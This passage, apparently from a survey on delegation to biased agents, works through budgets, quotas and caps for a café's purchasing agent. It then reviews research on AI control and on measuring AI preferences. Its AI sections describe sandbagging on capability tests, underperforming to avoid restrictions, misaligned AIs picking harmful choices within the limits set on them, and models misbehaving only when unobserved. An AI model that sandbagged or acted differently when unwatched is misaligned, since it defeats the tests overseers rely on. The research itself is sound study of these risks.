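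Adding branches wouldn't make the budget perform well in the third row. As the number of branches grows, the budget's loss approaches 0.040, the loss under full discretion, while the ranking rule's loss approaches 0.029, the same as the interval's. Narrowing the list helps a little. With ten branches, moving every amount about 18% closer to $1,000 raises the surplus share from 53% to 56%.

The ranking rule does surprisingly well in the last row because the agent has only two biases. These divide the branches into those it favours and the rest, and it still ranks the branches correctly within each group. Even if the two biases were much further apart, the surplus share with ten branches would not fall below zero. If the biases instead took many widely separated values, the ranking would be close to random and the share would approach −82%.

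The interval does poorly in the last row because the owner set it for biases of up to 0.2. If she had known they could reach 0.4, she could have narrowed it to $900 to $1,100, which would have given a surplus share of 10%.

### When the owner knows where the bias differs

Drift is much less harmful if the owner can predict it. Expanding the agent's payoff as before, but with a different bias at each branch, shows that it maximises

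(the owner's total payoff) + 2 × (the sum of λᵢaᵢ).

Fixing the sum of the orders also fixes the second term when the bias is constant, but if the biases differ and are known, the owner can fix the weighted sum λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … + λ_N a_N instead. For example, if the bias is 0.3 at five city branches and 0.1 at five suburban ones, each dollar spent in the city should use up three times as much of the budget as a dollar spent in the suburbs. The surplus share is then 90% again. She needs to know only the ratios between the biases, because doubling all of them leaves the rule unchanged.

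If she knows which branches the agent treats alike but not how much it favours each group, she can give each group its own budget. The agent then can't move money from a group it dislikes to one it likes. She loses the information in one average for each budget, so with G groups and N branches the surplus share is 1 − G/N. Two budgets for ten branches give a surplus share of 80%, however much the groups' biases differ. A single budget does about as well, at 78%, if five branches have a bias of 0.1 and the other five 0.3. If the biases are +0.2 and −0.2, its share is only 42%, and splitting it is clearly worthwhile.

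With five budgets, each covering two branches, the surplus share of each budget is 50%. If the owner suspects that no two branches are alike, she needs a separate budget for each of the ten branches. A budget for a single branch is a fixed order, so she is no longer delegating anything.

### Why unlimited drift defeats every rule

Even a more sophisticated rule can't avoid this outcome in the worst case if the owner thinks the agent could have any bias at any branch, with no limit on how large the biases are or how much they differ.

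1. Because she can't observe the states, any rule amounts to a menu of possible sets of orders, or of lotteries over them, and the menu is the same in every state.
2. Take an agent whose bias at branch i is t × wᵢ, where the weights w₁, …, w_N can differ. From each set of orders on the menu, the agent gets the owner's total payoff plus 2t × (the sum of wᵢaᵢ). As t grows, the second term outweighs the first, provided that there is some limit on the size of the orders.
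3. For almost every choice of weights, one set of average orders has a higher weighted sum than all the others on the menu. As t grows, the agent's average orders approach this set whatever the states are.
4. The owner's loss therefore can't end up below the loss from fixed orders. Any random variation around these average orders only adds to it.

No rule guarantees her more than she could get by choosing fixed orders herself instead of delegating. This extends Frankel's argument for budgets, where the weights are all equal, so every permitted set of orders has the same weighted sum. If the weights differ even slightly, the sums can differ too. An agent that cares 1% more about spending at the airport branch than anywhere else, and cares enough about spending, will put as much of the budget there as it can.

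Having more decisions doesn't help either, since the argument is the same for ten branches or ten thousand. If preferences drifted randomly, the owner could at least adjust her list for the typical amount of variation, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover the agent whose biases fit her rule worst.

A limit on the size of the bias restores a guarantee. If no bias is larger than 0.2 in either direction and the biases don't depend on the states, the interval from $700 to $1,300 has a surplus share of at least 65%. This holds even if the biases differ between branches or change every week, because each order's expected loss depends only on the bias in that order. If the biases can also depend on the states, the guarantee falls to 52%, because the agent could order $200 too much whenever the right order is below $1,000 and $200 too little whenever it is above, and the interval would not stop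 it. A single budget for ten branches guarantees only 42%, which is its share when half the biases are +0.2 and half are −0.2. An owner choosing between the interval and the budget therefore has to ask whether she is more confident that the bias is limited in size or that it is the same everywhere.

Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians’ Hands*, study a closely related problem for a single decision. Voters write a constitution without knowing the circumstances a future politician will face or the policies the politician will prefer. The best constitution sets a floor and a cap on policy and leaves the politician free between them. If an agent draws a new bias for each order, its owner can treat it as a new politician each time.

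### Preferences that change over time

The owner of a single café may worry less about an agent favouring some branches than about its preferences changing from week to week. These changes need not affect a budget at all.

Suppose a software update in the sixth week of a ten-week budget raises the agent's bias from 0.1 to 0.3. In each of the first five weeks, the agent wants to overspend by $100 in that week and in every later one. After the update, it wants to overspend by $300 in every remaining week. At each point, the agent therefore maximises the owner's payoff plus a constant times the remaining budget. Because it can't change the remaining budget, it divides the money exactly as the owner would want, and the surplus share stays at 71%, as it would with a constant bias. This holds for any sequence of changes, as long as the agent always applies its current bias equally to the present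 and the future. The same is true of a sequential quota, because the amounts left on the list also have a fixed sum.

The damage comes from the agent treating this week differently from later weeks. For example, a time-inconsistent agent might want to overspend by λ now but value later weeks exactly as the owner does.

With two weeks and a budget of $2,000, the orders have to add up to 1 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the first week, this agent minimises

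(a₁ − θ₁ − λ)² + E(1 − a₁ − θ₂)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2a₁ = θ₁ + λ + 1/2, so

a₁ = 1/4 + θ₁/2 + λ/2.

At λ = 0.2, the agent orders $100 more in the first week than the owner would want, given the budget, and $100 less in the second. The expected loss per order rises by λ²/4, from 0.0625 to 0.0725. The surplus share is 1/4 − 3λ², so it falls from 25% to 13%. Separate weekly caps of $1,300 would have a surplus share of 65%.

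A longer budget doesn't solve the problem. With k orders left, the agent raises the current order by λ(k − 1)/k and takes the money in equal parts from the others. This adds λ²(k − 1)/k to the owner's expected loss. Adding up these losses over N weeks gives a surplus share of

(1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N) × (1 − λ²/σ²).

The first factor is the share with a constant bias, and the second is the share under full discretion. With ten weeks and λ = 0.2, the result is 71% × 52%, or 37%. It approaches 52% as the number of weeks grows, because the agent can make up for overspending now with small cuts in many later weeks, so the budget hardly restrains it. So whenever the owner prefers full discretion to a fixed order for this agent, she also prefers full discretion to a budget.

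The same formula, with τ² in place of λ², applies to an agent that draws an independent bias each week and knows that its current bias won't last. When it wants a large order, it takes the money from later weeks when it expects to want less.

Quotas are less vulnerable to an agent that favours the present, because they don't let it choose how much extra to order. With two weeks and the list of $875 and $1,125, the agent uses the larger amount first if the right order is above $800, while the owner would set the threshold at $1,000. The resulting loss is λ²/8 per order, half the loss under the budget. At λ = 0.2, the quota's surplus share falls from 19% to 13%, and the budget, which loses more, is only slightly better.

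### When today's need predicts tomorrow's

Governments have the same difficulty with public spending. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) models a government that learns each year whether its need for spending is high or low. Like the later self in the savings model of Amador and colleagues, it gives too much weight to the present once it knows its need. It also has a lifetime budget, since it must eventually repay its debts, but this doesn't stop it from spending too much too soon.

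If a government's need to spend in one year doesn't help predict its need in the next, the best rule is a limit on debt that depends on how much the government already owes but not on the needs it reported in the past. This rule doesn't use next year's policy to reward or punish this year's spending. Suppose it did punish high spending this year with a bad policy next year. A government that had lied about its need would suffer no more from that policy than one that had told the truth, because both would have the same expectations about next year. The punishment would therefore do harm without making lying less attractive.

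Persistent needs change this, because the rule can then discourage false reports by basing the second year's savings rate on the first year's report. One of Halac and Yared's examples has three years, with needs of 2 or 3, a discount factor of 0.9 and a present bias of β = 0.6. Suppose there is an 80% chance that each year's need is the same as the last. The best single savings rate for the second year is then 46% of the government's remaining resources after a year of high need, and 49% after a year of low need. Suppose the rule requires slightly less than 46% after a report of high need. A government that told the truth loses almost nothing, because it is still very close to its best rate. A government that falsely reported a high need is moved even further from its best rate of 49%, so it has less reason to lie in the first year.

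The threat of a looser rule next year thus prevents overspending this year. This threat works only when needs are partly persistent. If needs are independent from year to year or never change, the best savings rate for the second year is the same after either report, so a looser rule would hurt an honest government just as much as a dishonest one.

These incentives make the rule complicated. It depends on the whole history of needs, and large and small distortions alternate during a long series of high-need years. Repeated periods of loose discipline can eventually drive the government to its maximum debt. The government must also commit to a future policy that it would later want to change. Halac and Yared find that if governments can revise the rule each year, the result is again a simple debt limit that depends only on current debt and the previous year's need.

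A government may also break the rule. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) models a government that has full discretion and faces only limited penalties. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any violation. If penalties are weak and years of great need are rare, the government can be expected to break the limit in those years.

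### Several agents with changing preferences

In *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*, Escobar and Toikka (2013) allow the agents' own payoffs to change over time. Each agent's private information follows a Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its current one, and everyone knows the probabilities. The aim is to reach outcomes that are efficient for the agents themselves.

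A simple quota on reports can fail when there are several agents. In one example, two firms with changing costs want to share a market so that the firm with the lower cost always makes the sale. The price is 10, the first firm's cost is 2 or 5, and the second firm's cost is 4 or 6. Each cost has a 90% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. Under a quota, each firm has to report its lower cost half the time.

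If both firms report their costs honestly, the second firm sells in a quarter of the periods and earns an average of 1.50 per period. But it can do better by reporting its lower cost whenever the first firm reported its higher cost in the previous period. It then sells in 45% of the periods and earns an average of 2.25 while still meeting the quota, even though its cost is 6 in half of those sales.

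Escobar and Toikka's remedy is to check, as well as overall frequencies, whether a firm's next reports after each combination of past reports are as varied as honest ones would be. If a firm fails, the mechanism replaces its later reports with random ones drawn from the known process. If the firms are patient enough, this brings profits close to the efficient level. The additional tests are needed because each firm can learn from the other's reports. Escobar and Toikka note that ordinary quotas were enough in a study by Renault, Solan and Vieille, where private information was persistent but only one side had it.

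This result helps the café owner less than it might seem to, because an efficient plan should take the firms' changing costs into account, whereas the owner wants the orders to follow the states and not the agent's changing tastes. The tests also require knowing the probability of every change. Ball and Kattwinkel further object that the proofs in this line of work put limits on the agents' payoffs without working out how the agents behave. The proofs therefore reveal little about the agents' decisions, on which the principal's payoff depends.

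## Setting limits when the agent's alignment is unknown

Most of the agents discussed so far want what the principal wants, with some bias. An owner who has an AI system assign her orders to branches may also worry that it wants the opposite of what she wants. Linked limits offer little protection against such an agent, which would give the large orders to the wrong branches.

### An AI that may be aligned or opposed

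In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who may let an AI decide which patients receive a risky treatment. Her payoff is 1 for each treated patient who benefits, −1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and 0 for each untreated patient. She knows what share of each group, such as an age group, would benefit, but not which patients would or how their medical records relate to the outcome. She also doesn't know whether the AI is aligned and maximises her payoff, or misaligned and minimises it.

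She can limit the AI in two ways. She can set a treatment quota, which fixes the share of each group that receives the treatment and lets the AI pick the patients. She can also restrict the AI's information so that it can't separate patients too precisely by their chance of benefit. To do this, she sets a lower and an upper bound on any patient's probability of benefit, given what the AI sees. Bounds of 0 and 1 allow information that identifies exactly who would benefit. If both bounds equal the group's average, the AI can't tell which patients in the group are more likely to benefit.

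In one of their examples, 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment, so out of 180 patients, 80 would benefit and 100 would not. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody, since treating everyone would give her 80 − 100 = −20. Suppose she judges each set of limits by a weighted average of its worst case (5/8) and its best case (3/8).

| Limits on the AI | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
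|---|---|---|---|
| AI not used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 80 | −100 | −32.5 |
| Quota of 80 patients | 80 | −80 | −20 |
| Quota of 30 patients | 30 | −30 | −7.5 |
| Restricted information | 30 | −50 | −20 |
| Restricted information and quota of 30 | 30 | −10 | 5 |

The restriction in the last two rows is a lower bound of 1/3, so every patient the AI can single out has at least a one-in-three chance of benefiting. At best, the AI can then identify 30 patients who are certain to benefit, leaving 150 others, of whom 50 would benefit. With a quota of 30, an aligned AI treats the 30 who are certain to benefit, while a misaligned AI treats 30 of the others, of whom 10 benefit and 20 do not. Fudenberg and Liang show that no other combination of limits does better at this weight.

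With unrestricted information, each extra success the designer might gain by changing the quota also risks one extra failure, whether the quota is 30 or 80. If she puts more than half the weight on the worst case, she shouldn't use the AI at all. Restricting the information gives her three possible successes for each unit of possible loss. She still needs the quota, because without it a misaligned AI would treat all 150 patients in the less promising group.

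The best restriction is one-sided. In a group where treatment usually fails, the designer should always let the AI identify patients who are certain to benefit. She may have to withhold information that identifies patients who are certain not to, because a misaligned AI would treat them first. If p is the share who benefit and η is the weight on the worst case, the best lower bound is

1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)),

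as long as this is between 0 and p. In a group where treatment usually works, she would treat everyone without the AI, so its job is to choose whom to leave out. She should then restrict its ability to identify patients who are certain to benefit.

A more cautious designer also uses the AI in fewer groups. Fudenberg and Liang's example has three groups, in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients benefit. By their formulas, she should stop using the AI in these groups when the weight she puts on the worst case reaches 0.90, 0.71 and 0.56 respectively. The lower bound can't exceed the group's average chance of benefiting, so it protects patients best when that average is close to one half. In the third group, a misaligned AI can always find patients with at most a 10% chance of benefiting, and treating each one lowers her payoff by at least 0.8 on average.

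An earlier version of the model, which Fudenberg and Liang (2025) published under the same title, had no quota. In it, the AI reports how the records relate to the outcome, and the designer treats everyone whose reported chance of benefiting is at least one half. Suppose 40% of patients would benefit, and the records divide patients into groups of 40% and 60%. If the smaller group contains everyone who would benefit, a misaligned AI can report that nobody in that group would benefit and that two thirds of the larger group would. This matches the known average of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie, and she treats 60% of patients without helping any of them. A quota of 40% would limit the damage to 40% of patients. The 2026 version shows that replacing the report with a quota never makes the designer worse off.

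These limits don't require the AI's preferences to be stable. The worst case covers every choice of patients that the limits allow, so an AI that is aligned on some patients and misaligned on others can't do more harm than the worst case. But the designer can't guarantee herself more than she would get without the AI, which matches the earlier result for agents whose biases can drift without limit.

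The information bounds would be hard to set in practice. An AI may find patterns in medical records that nobody else knows about, so the designer can't easily tell how much the records reveal. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose any bounds and leave open how to derive them from real data.

### Capabilities that an agent can hide

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers a designer who does not know the agent's type, which includes its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. The designer first gathers evidence from a test, an interview or a trial period, and then decides which actions to permit or reward. The agent could give a false impression in the first stage and ignore its instructions in the second, so the rules have to deter both together.

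Passing a test proves that an agent has at least the capability the test requires, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks the capability, because a capable agent can fail on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models did this after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that the agent need not plan this behavior, because if developers retrain or remove every model whose misconduct they detect, the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

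Their main example uses the same losses and uniformly distributed states as the café example. Suppose the owner's purchasing software is equally likely to be a basic or an advanced version. The basic version can't place orders above $1,400 and is biased toward ordering $100 too much. The advanced version can place any order and is biased toward ordering $300 too much. If the owner knew which version she had, she would cap the basic one at $1,400 and the advanced one at $1,200, for an average surplus share of 62%.

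If she uses a test to decide which cap applies, the advanced version will fail it to get the looser cap, and the share falls to 57%. To prevent this, the cap must never fall as the score rises. The best cap that meets this condition is the same for both versions:

c = 1 − √(the average of λ²).

This is about 0.776, or $1,276, and gives a surplus share of 60%. The test is then useless. The cap is lower than the $1,300 she would set if she were certain the bias was $200, because the larger bias does disproportionate harm.

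Now suppose the advanced version has the $100 bias and the basic version has the $300 bias. The owner wants to give the advanced version the looser cap, so the advanced version has no reason to fail the test, and the basic version can't pass it. She gets the full 62%, as if she had already known which version she had. How useful a capability test is therefore depends on whether more capable agents are more or less biased, which the owner has to know from another source.

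Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. If those safeguards restrict what a model can do, a strategic model has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately score lower on capability tests. Researchers have tried to expose hidden capabilities by adding a small amount of noise to a model, which might make some kinds of sandbagging harder.

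Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends this approach to agents that act repeatedly. In one example, an agent dislikes scoring below its ability, but a high score makes its later deployment less likely. It underperforms by

δBων,

where B is the value it places on deployment, δ is the weight it gives to the future, ν is how much each point reduces its chance of deployment, and ω is the probability that the score counts. With B = 1, δ = 0.9 and ν = 0.5, an agent capable of 0.8 scores 0.35 if the score always counts and 0.575 if it counts half the time. A tester who knew all four numbers could correct for the shortfall, but B is part of the preferences that she doesn't know.

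### When a misaligned agent is still worth using

A principal who looks only at worst cases would rarely use a capable agent. Herrmann and colleagues instead compare expected payoffs. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She can't see inside, so she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he shared her preferences, he would raise her average to 2.33. But he overvalues opening the box by 4 half the time and undervalues it by 3 the other half, which reduces her average to 1.92. She should therefore decide for herself, although this gains her only 0.08 on average.

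An agent may also have options that the principal lacks. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67, and gets 0.67 per box by refusing the last one. Bob knows no more than she does and wants the same things, but he also has access to boxes worth 2.5 and 5. If he chooses for her, her average rises to 1.90, so she would gain even if he kept 1.20 per box for himself. Herrmann and colleagues note that she might even delegate to someone who wanted to minimise her payoff, provided his worst option was better than her best. But an agent's extra options may also include much worse ones.

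The designer can choose between Fudenberg and Liang's limits in the same way if she is willing to assign a probability q to the AI being aligned. Suppose an aligned AI produces the best case in the table and a misaligned one the worst. With the quota of 80 and unrestricted information, her expected payoff is 160q − 80, which is positive when q is above 50%. With both limits, it is 40q − 10, which is positive when q is above 25%. If q is above about 58%, she should switch to the looser limits, because the tighter ones give up too many successes.

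These calculations leave out the cost of drafting and checking limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that for critical tasks, the cost of monitoring an AI agent may make a human the cheaper choice. They expect lower costs for routine work that is easy to monitor, and recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than on drafting an email. In the café, the best cap for a bias of 0.2 reduces the owner's loss by about a quarter. If writing and enforcing the cap costs more than it saves her, she should let the agent order freely. A single rule for hundreds of similar orders is easier to justify, since she writes it only once.

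### Limits that widen with a good record

An owner who is unsure of an agent can start with a tight limit and loosen it if things go well. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version of this in which the principal repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and sees the payoff each time. They tested a standard algorithm that favours the option with the better record but keeps trying one it has rarely used. In preliminary simulations, it moved towards the best choice. They find this unsurprising because the agent in their model follows a fixed policy, so delegating has a constant average payoff that the principal can learn. They also warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

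To learn this way, the café owner would have to pay for an audit that reveals what the right order was. If the agent's bias is constant, one audited week is enough, provided the cap didn't limit the agent's order that week. If the right order was $800 and the agent ordered $1,000, she knows it will try to order $200 too much every other week.

If the bias is instead +0.2 or −0.2 at random each week, she could learn from a thousand audits how often each one occurs, but not which comes next. Gradual drift falls between these cases. Suppose 90% of any departure from the average bias carries over to the next week, with a random change added. An exact observation of one week's bias then explains 81% of the variance in the next week's bias, but only 12% of the variance in the bias ten weeks later. The owner should give old audits less weight, and a software update may make all of them irrelevant.

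An agent's record is also less informative if the agent knows that its freedom depends on that record. Bergemann and colleagues count behaviour during a trial period as a kind of report. An agent that has done difficult tasks well must be capable of them, but one that has shown restraint may still be misaligned, since any agent that can overspend can also choose not to.

For example, suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent is misaligned, and that a misaligned agent would overspend in half of all weeks. After ten weeks without overspending, the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.01%. If a misaligned agent would instead wait until she loosened the limit, the probability is still 10% after those ten weeks. Fudenberg and Liang cite a proposal by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen to make tests indistinguishable from real tasks for an AI with imperfect memory. With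 enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment or has to behave well throughout.

A principal can also give an agent more freedom as a reward for restraint, without having learned anything new about what the agent wants. In *Repeated Delegation* (2020), Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos study a principal who relies on an agent to judge projects, knowing that the agent would like to fund all of them. The agent holds back on bad projects today because the principal will let it fund some bad ones later. The best arrangements work like a budget that changes with the agent's past choices.

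Tian gives a different reason to widen limits over time. At first, the principal gives the agent less control than would be efficient, to reduce what she must pay for its private information about its capability. As that capability changes, the initial information becomes less relevant. If 80% of it carries over from one period to the next, this part of the restriction is only 41% as large in the fifth period as in the first. Because the private information in Tian's example concerns capability, the result isn't a reason to trust a possibly misaligned agent more as time passes.

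Preference drift weakens both the evidence from an agent's past behaviour and the agent's incentive to earn more freedom. An agent will spend less now to get a looser limit later only if it expects to want the extra spending then. It has less reason to hold back if an update may change what it wants, or if a different model will inherit the looser limit.

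## How stable the preferences of AI agents are

An owner who uses a budget, a ranking or a quota needs to know how much her agent's bias changes from one decision to the next. If the agent is built on a language model, researchers can give it the same choice hundreds of times, vary the wording or the task, and see whether its answer changes. They have mostly done this with hypothetical choices and simulated jobs, so the results are only indirect evidence about the café.

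### Choices between hypothetical outcomes

The main evidence for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and required each to name the one it preferred. Each pair came up 20 times, ten in each order.

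They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a random component with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a language model has one utility function plus some noise, utilities fitted to some pairs should predict its choices in others. For GPT-4o they predicted 92% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models were generally more predictable. They also had fewer circular preferences, which occurred in less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

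The utilities correlated strongly with the original results when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long extracts from software-engineering tasks. Some apparent inconsistency was probably indifference. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o often chose whichever option was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose B. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels out this bias.

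Such a model comes close to Frankel's assumption of one utility function for all decisions. But a consistent agent can still have favourites. Mazeika and colleagues found that models implicitly valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Similarly, a purchasing agent that always favoured the airport branch would have coherent preferences and still misuse a budget. Its coherence would make the favouritism predictable, so if the owner discovered it, she could give the airport branch its own limit.

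A utility function that stays the same when questions are reworded may still change when developers retrain the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to imitate the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Before the training, its answers to open-ended questions matched the option with the highest fitted utility only 37% of the time. Larger models did better, but for this small model, the utilities were a poor guide to what it would do when it wasn't given two labelled options.

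### The same choice in different tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that rewording a question doesn't change the model's task. The software extracts in the earlier experiment were unrelated to the choice that followed. Trhlik and colleagues instead asked five models to make each choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason at some length before choosing. The researchers compared the answers with each other and with answers to the question alone.

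In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on six traits, including which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. The task significantly affected the models' choices in 37% of tests, each of which covered one model, one trait and one pair of tasks. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased questions and with different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. Paraphrasing had a significant effect in 10% of tests and temperature in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

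A second experiment used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money and the model's own shutdown.

| Model | Country tests in which the task mattered | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 44% | 1.7× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 60% | 2.2× |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 70% | 2.3× |
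| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 60% | 2.5× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 3.7× |

An exchange rate here is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. The last column gives its shift, which is its largest value across the five settings divided by its smallest. The median shift, averaged over the models, was 2.47×. Some of this is measurement error, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. The typical difference between two settings was 1.55×. The shifts can still reverse a decision. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

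The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But these outcomes range from nuclear war to a one-dollar debt, and an owner who divides money between similar branches needs the agent to be consistent about much smaller differences. For the outcomes that concern human lives, the correlation averaged 0.88 and was 0.71 between the two settings that differed most.

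To see roughly what such correlations would mean in the café, suppose the agent's ideal order is the right order plus a bias drawn separately for each branch and each setting. The correlation between its ideal orders in two settings is then σ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the variance of the right orders and τ² the variance of the bias. With many branches, the earlier formula for budgets would give a surplus share of 96% at a correlation of 0.96, 86% at 0.88 and 59% at 0.71. These shares are only an analogy, since nobody measured orders. They are also optimistic, because comparing settings can't reveal a favourite that the agent has in all of them.

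The changes follow a pattern, so they look more like a bias that varies by context than random noise. All five models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. An owner could avoid some of this variation by having the agent place all orders under one budget in the same task, with the same instructions. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a model's own preferences change or only its guess about what the reader expects. All four of their tasks involve writing for an audience, so the preferences of an agent that only places orders may vary less.

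### Several orderings in one model

A model might also switch between preferences when nothing in the task has changed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for this in seven open-weight models. The models compared pairs of items from four lists of 50, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled answers to each version repeatedly.

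Suppose a model has a single ranking, and its random errors are equally large for every item. If it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as either of those. All seven models violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

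Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets some outcomes be noisier than others, which weakens this evidence against them. One very noisy outcome is enough to violate the condition even if the model has a single utility function. But their formula can't produce a full circle like the one in the example.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws one of several preference orderings each time it answers. They fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, which usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human respondents. The 4.9 is hard to interpret because it is close to the maximum the method allows, and in simulations the method became less accurate with five orderings.

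The mixture can't explain all of the inconsistency, because in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task it reduced to a single ordering and the choices were still inconsistent. Several orderings also appeared on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. An agent that makes this kind of mistake is wrong about the state of the world, whatever its preferences are.

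If the mixture explanation is right, it matters how the owner asks for her orders. An agent that handles each branch in a separate conversation may draw a different ordering every time, so its bias varies from order to order. If it ranks all ten branches in one answer and keeps to one ordering, it has a fixed but unknown type for that list, as in Frankel's model. Chawla and colleagues asked for only one comparison at a time, so their results can't show whether a model keeps to one ordering within an answer. But asking for the whole ranking at once takes little effort and seems the better choice.

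Averaging repeated answers helps less here than it does with random noise, because the average would still mix the different orderings. The result can be inconsistent even if each ordering is consistent, just as a majority of voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though no individual voter does.

### Delays, deadlines and stated principles

A budget spread over ten weeks works badly if the agent gives the current week special weight. Mazeika and colleagues report a possible sign of this in larger models, whose choices between immediate and delayed rewards fit a hyperbolic curve better than an exponential one, as human choices do. On a hyperbolic curve, a reward loses value quickly over the first days of delay and slowly after that. Someone with such preferences may choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days.

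The effect may be weaker in models than in people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports estimated discount rates below 0.005 for language models that answered a standard questionnaire about delayed rewards, compared with about 0.013 for people. Under the usual hyperbolic formula, with delays in days, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days at the human rate and after more than 200 days at the models' rates. Reasoning step by step also changed the rates, making a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

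Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on 960 investment questions that offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the question set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the late payment about half the time, and its answer depended mainly on which option came first. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

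This questionnaire measures whether a model can apply a deadline, so it provides little evidence about present bias. An agent whose choices follow the order of the options is making a systematic mistake, which the owner can correct for by asking again with the order reversed.

She might also ask the agent about its preferences directly. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific cases. For example, one general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and the specific cases asked whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would then hit one or two other people. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between general questions and specific cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For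 GPT-4.1, the gap ranged from 6 points on one moral question to 100 on one about risk.

Not all of these gaps show unstable preferences. A model that would let the car hit one person but not two is responding to the state, as a good agent should. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the specific cases the model chooses a partner itself in the role of "Peter" or "Kate", so the two answers can differ without contradiction. The experiment is still a reason not to base a cap on an agent's description of itself. The owner would learn more from what the agent orders in weeks when she knows the right order.

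### Goals in long tasks

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the first measurements of goal drift, which they define as an agent's tendency to deviate from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, with standing instructions (the system prompt) either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no orders to change course.

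The drift score is the share of available money that the agent put into stocks matching its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each setup. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents instructed to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those instructed to minimise emissions. A more emphatic prompt, with an instruction to ignore the other goal completely, reduced drift significantly in every case. With suitable prompting and tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens of text in the hardest setting.

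Small scores in this test may be noise. A run scores zero if the agent followed its goal more closely than in the comparison run, so random differences can only raise the average. If these differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent with no tendency to drift would still score about 0.04. Noise on this scale can't explain scores above 0.5.
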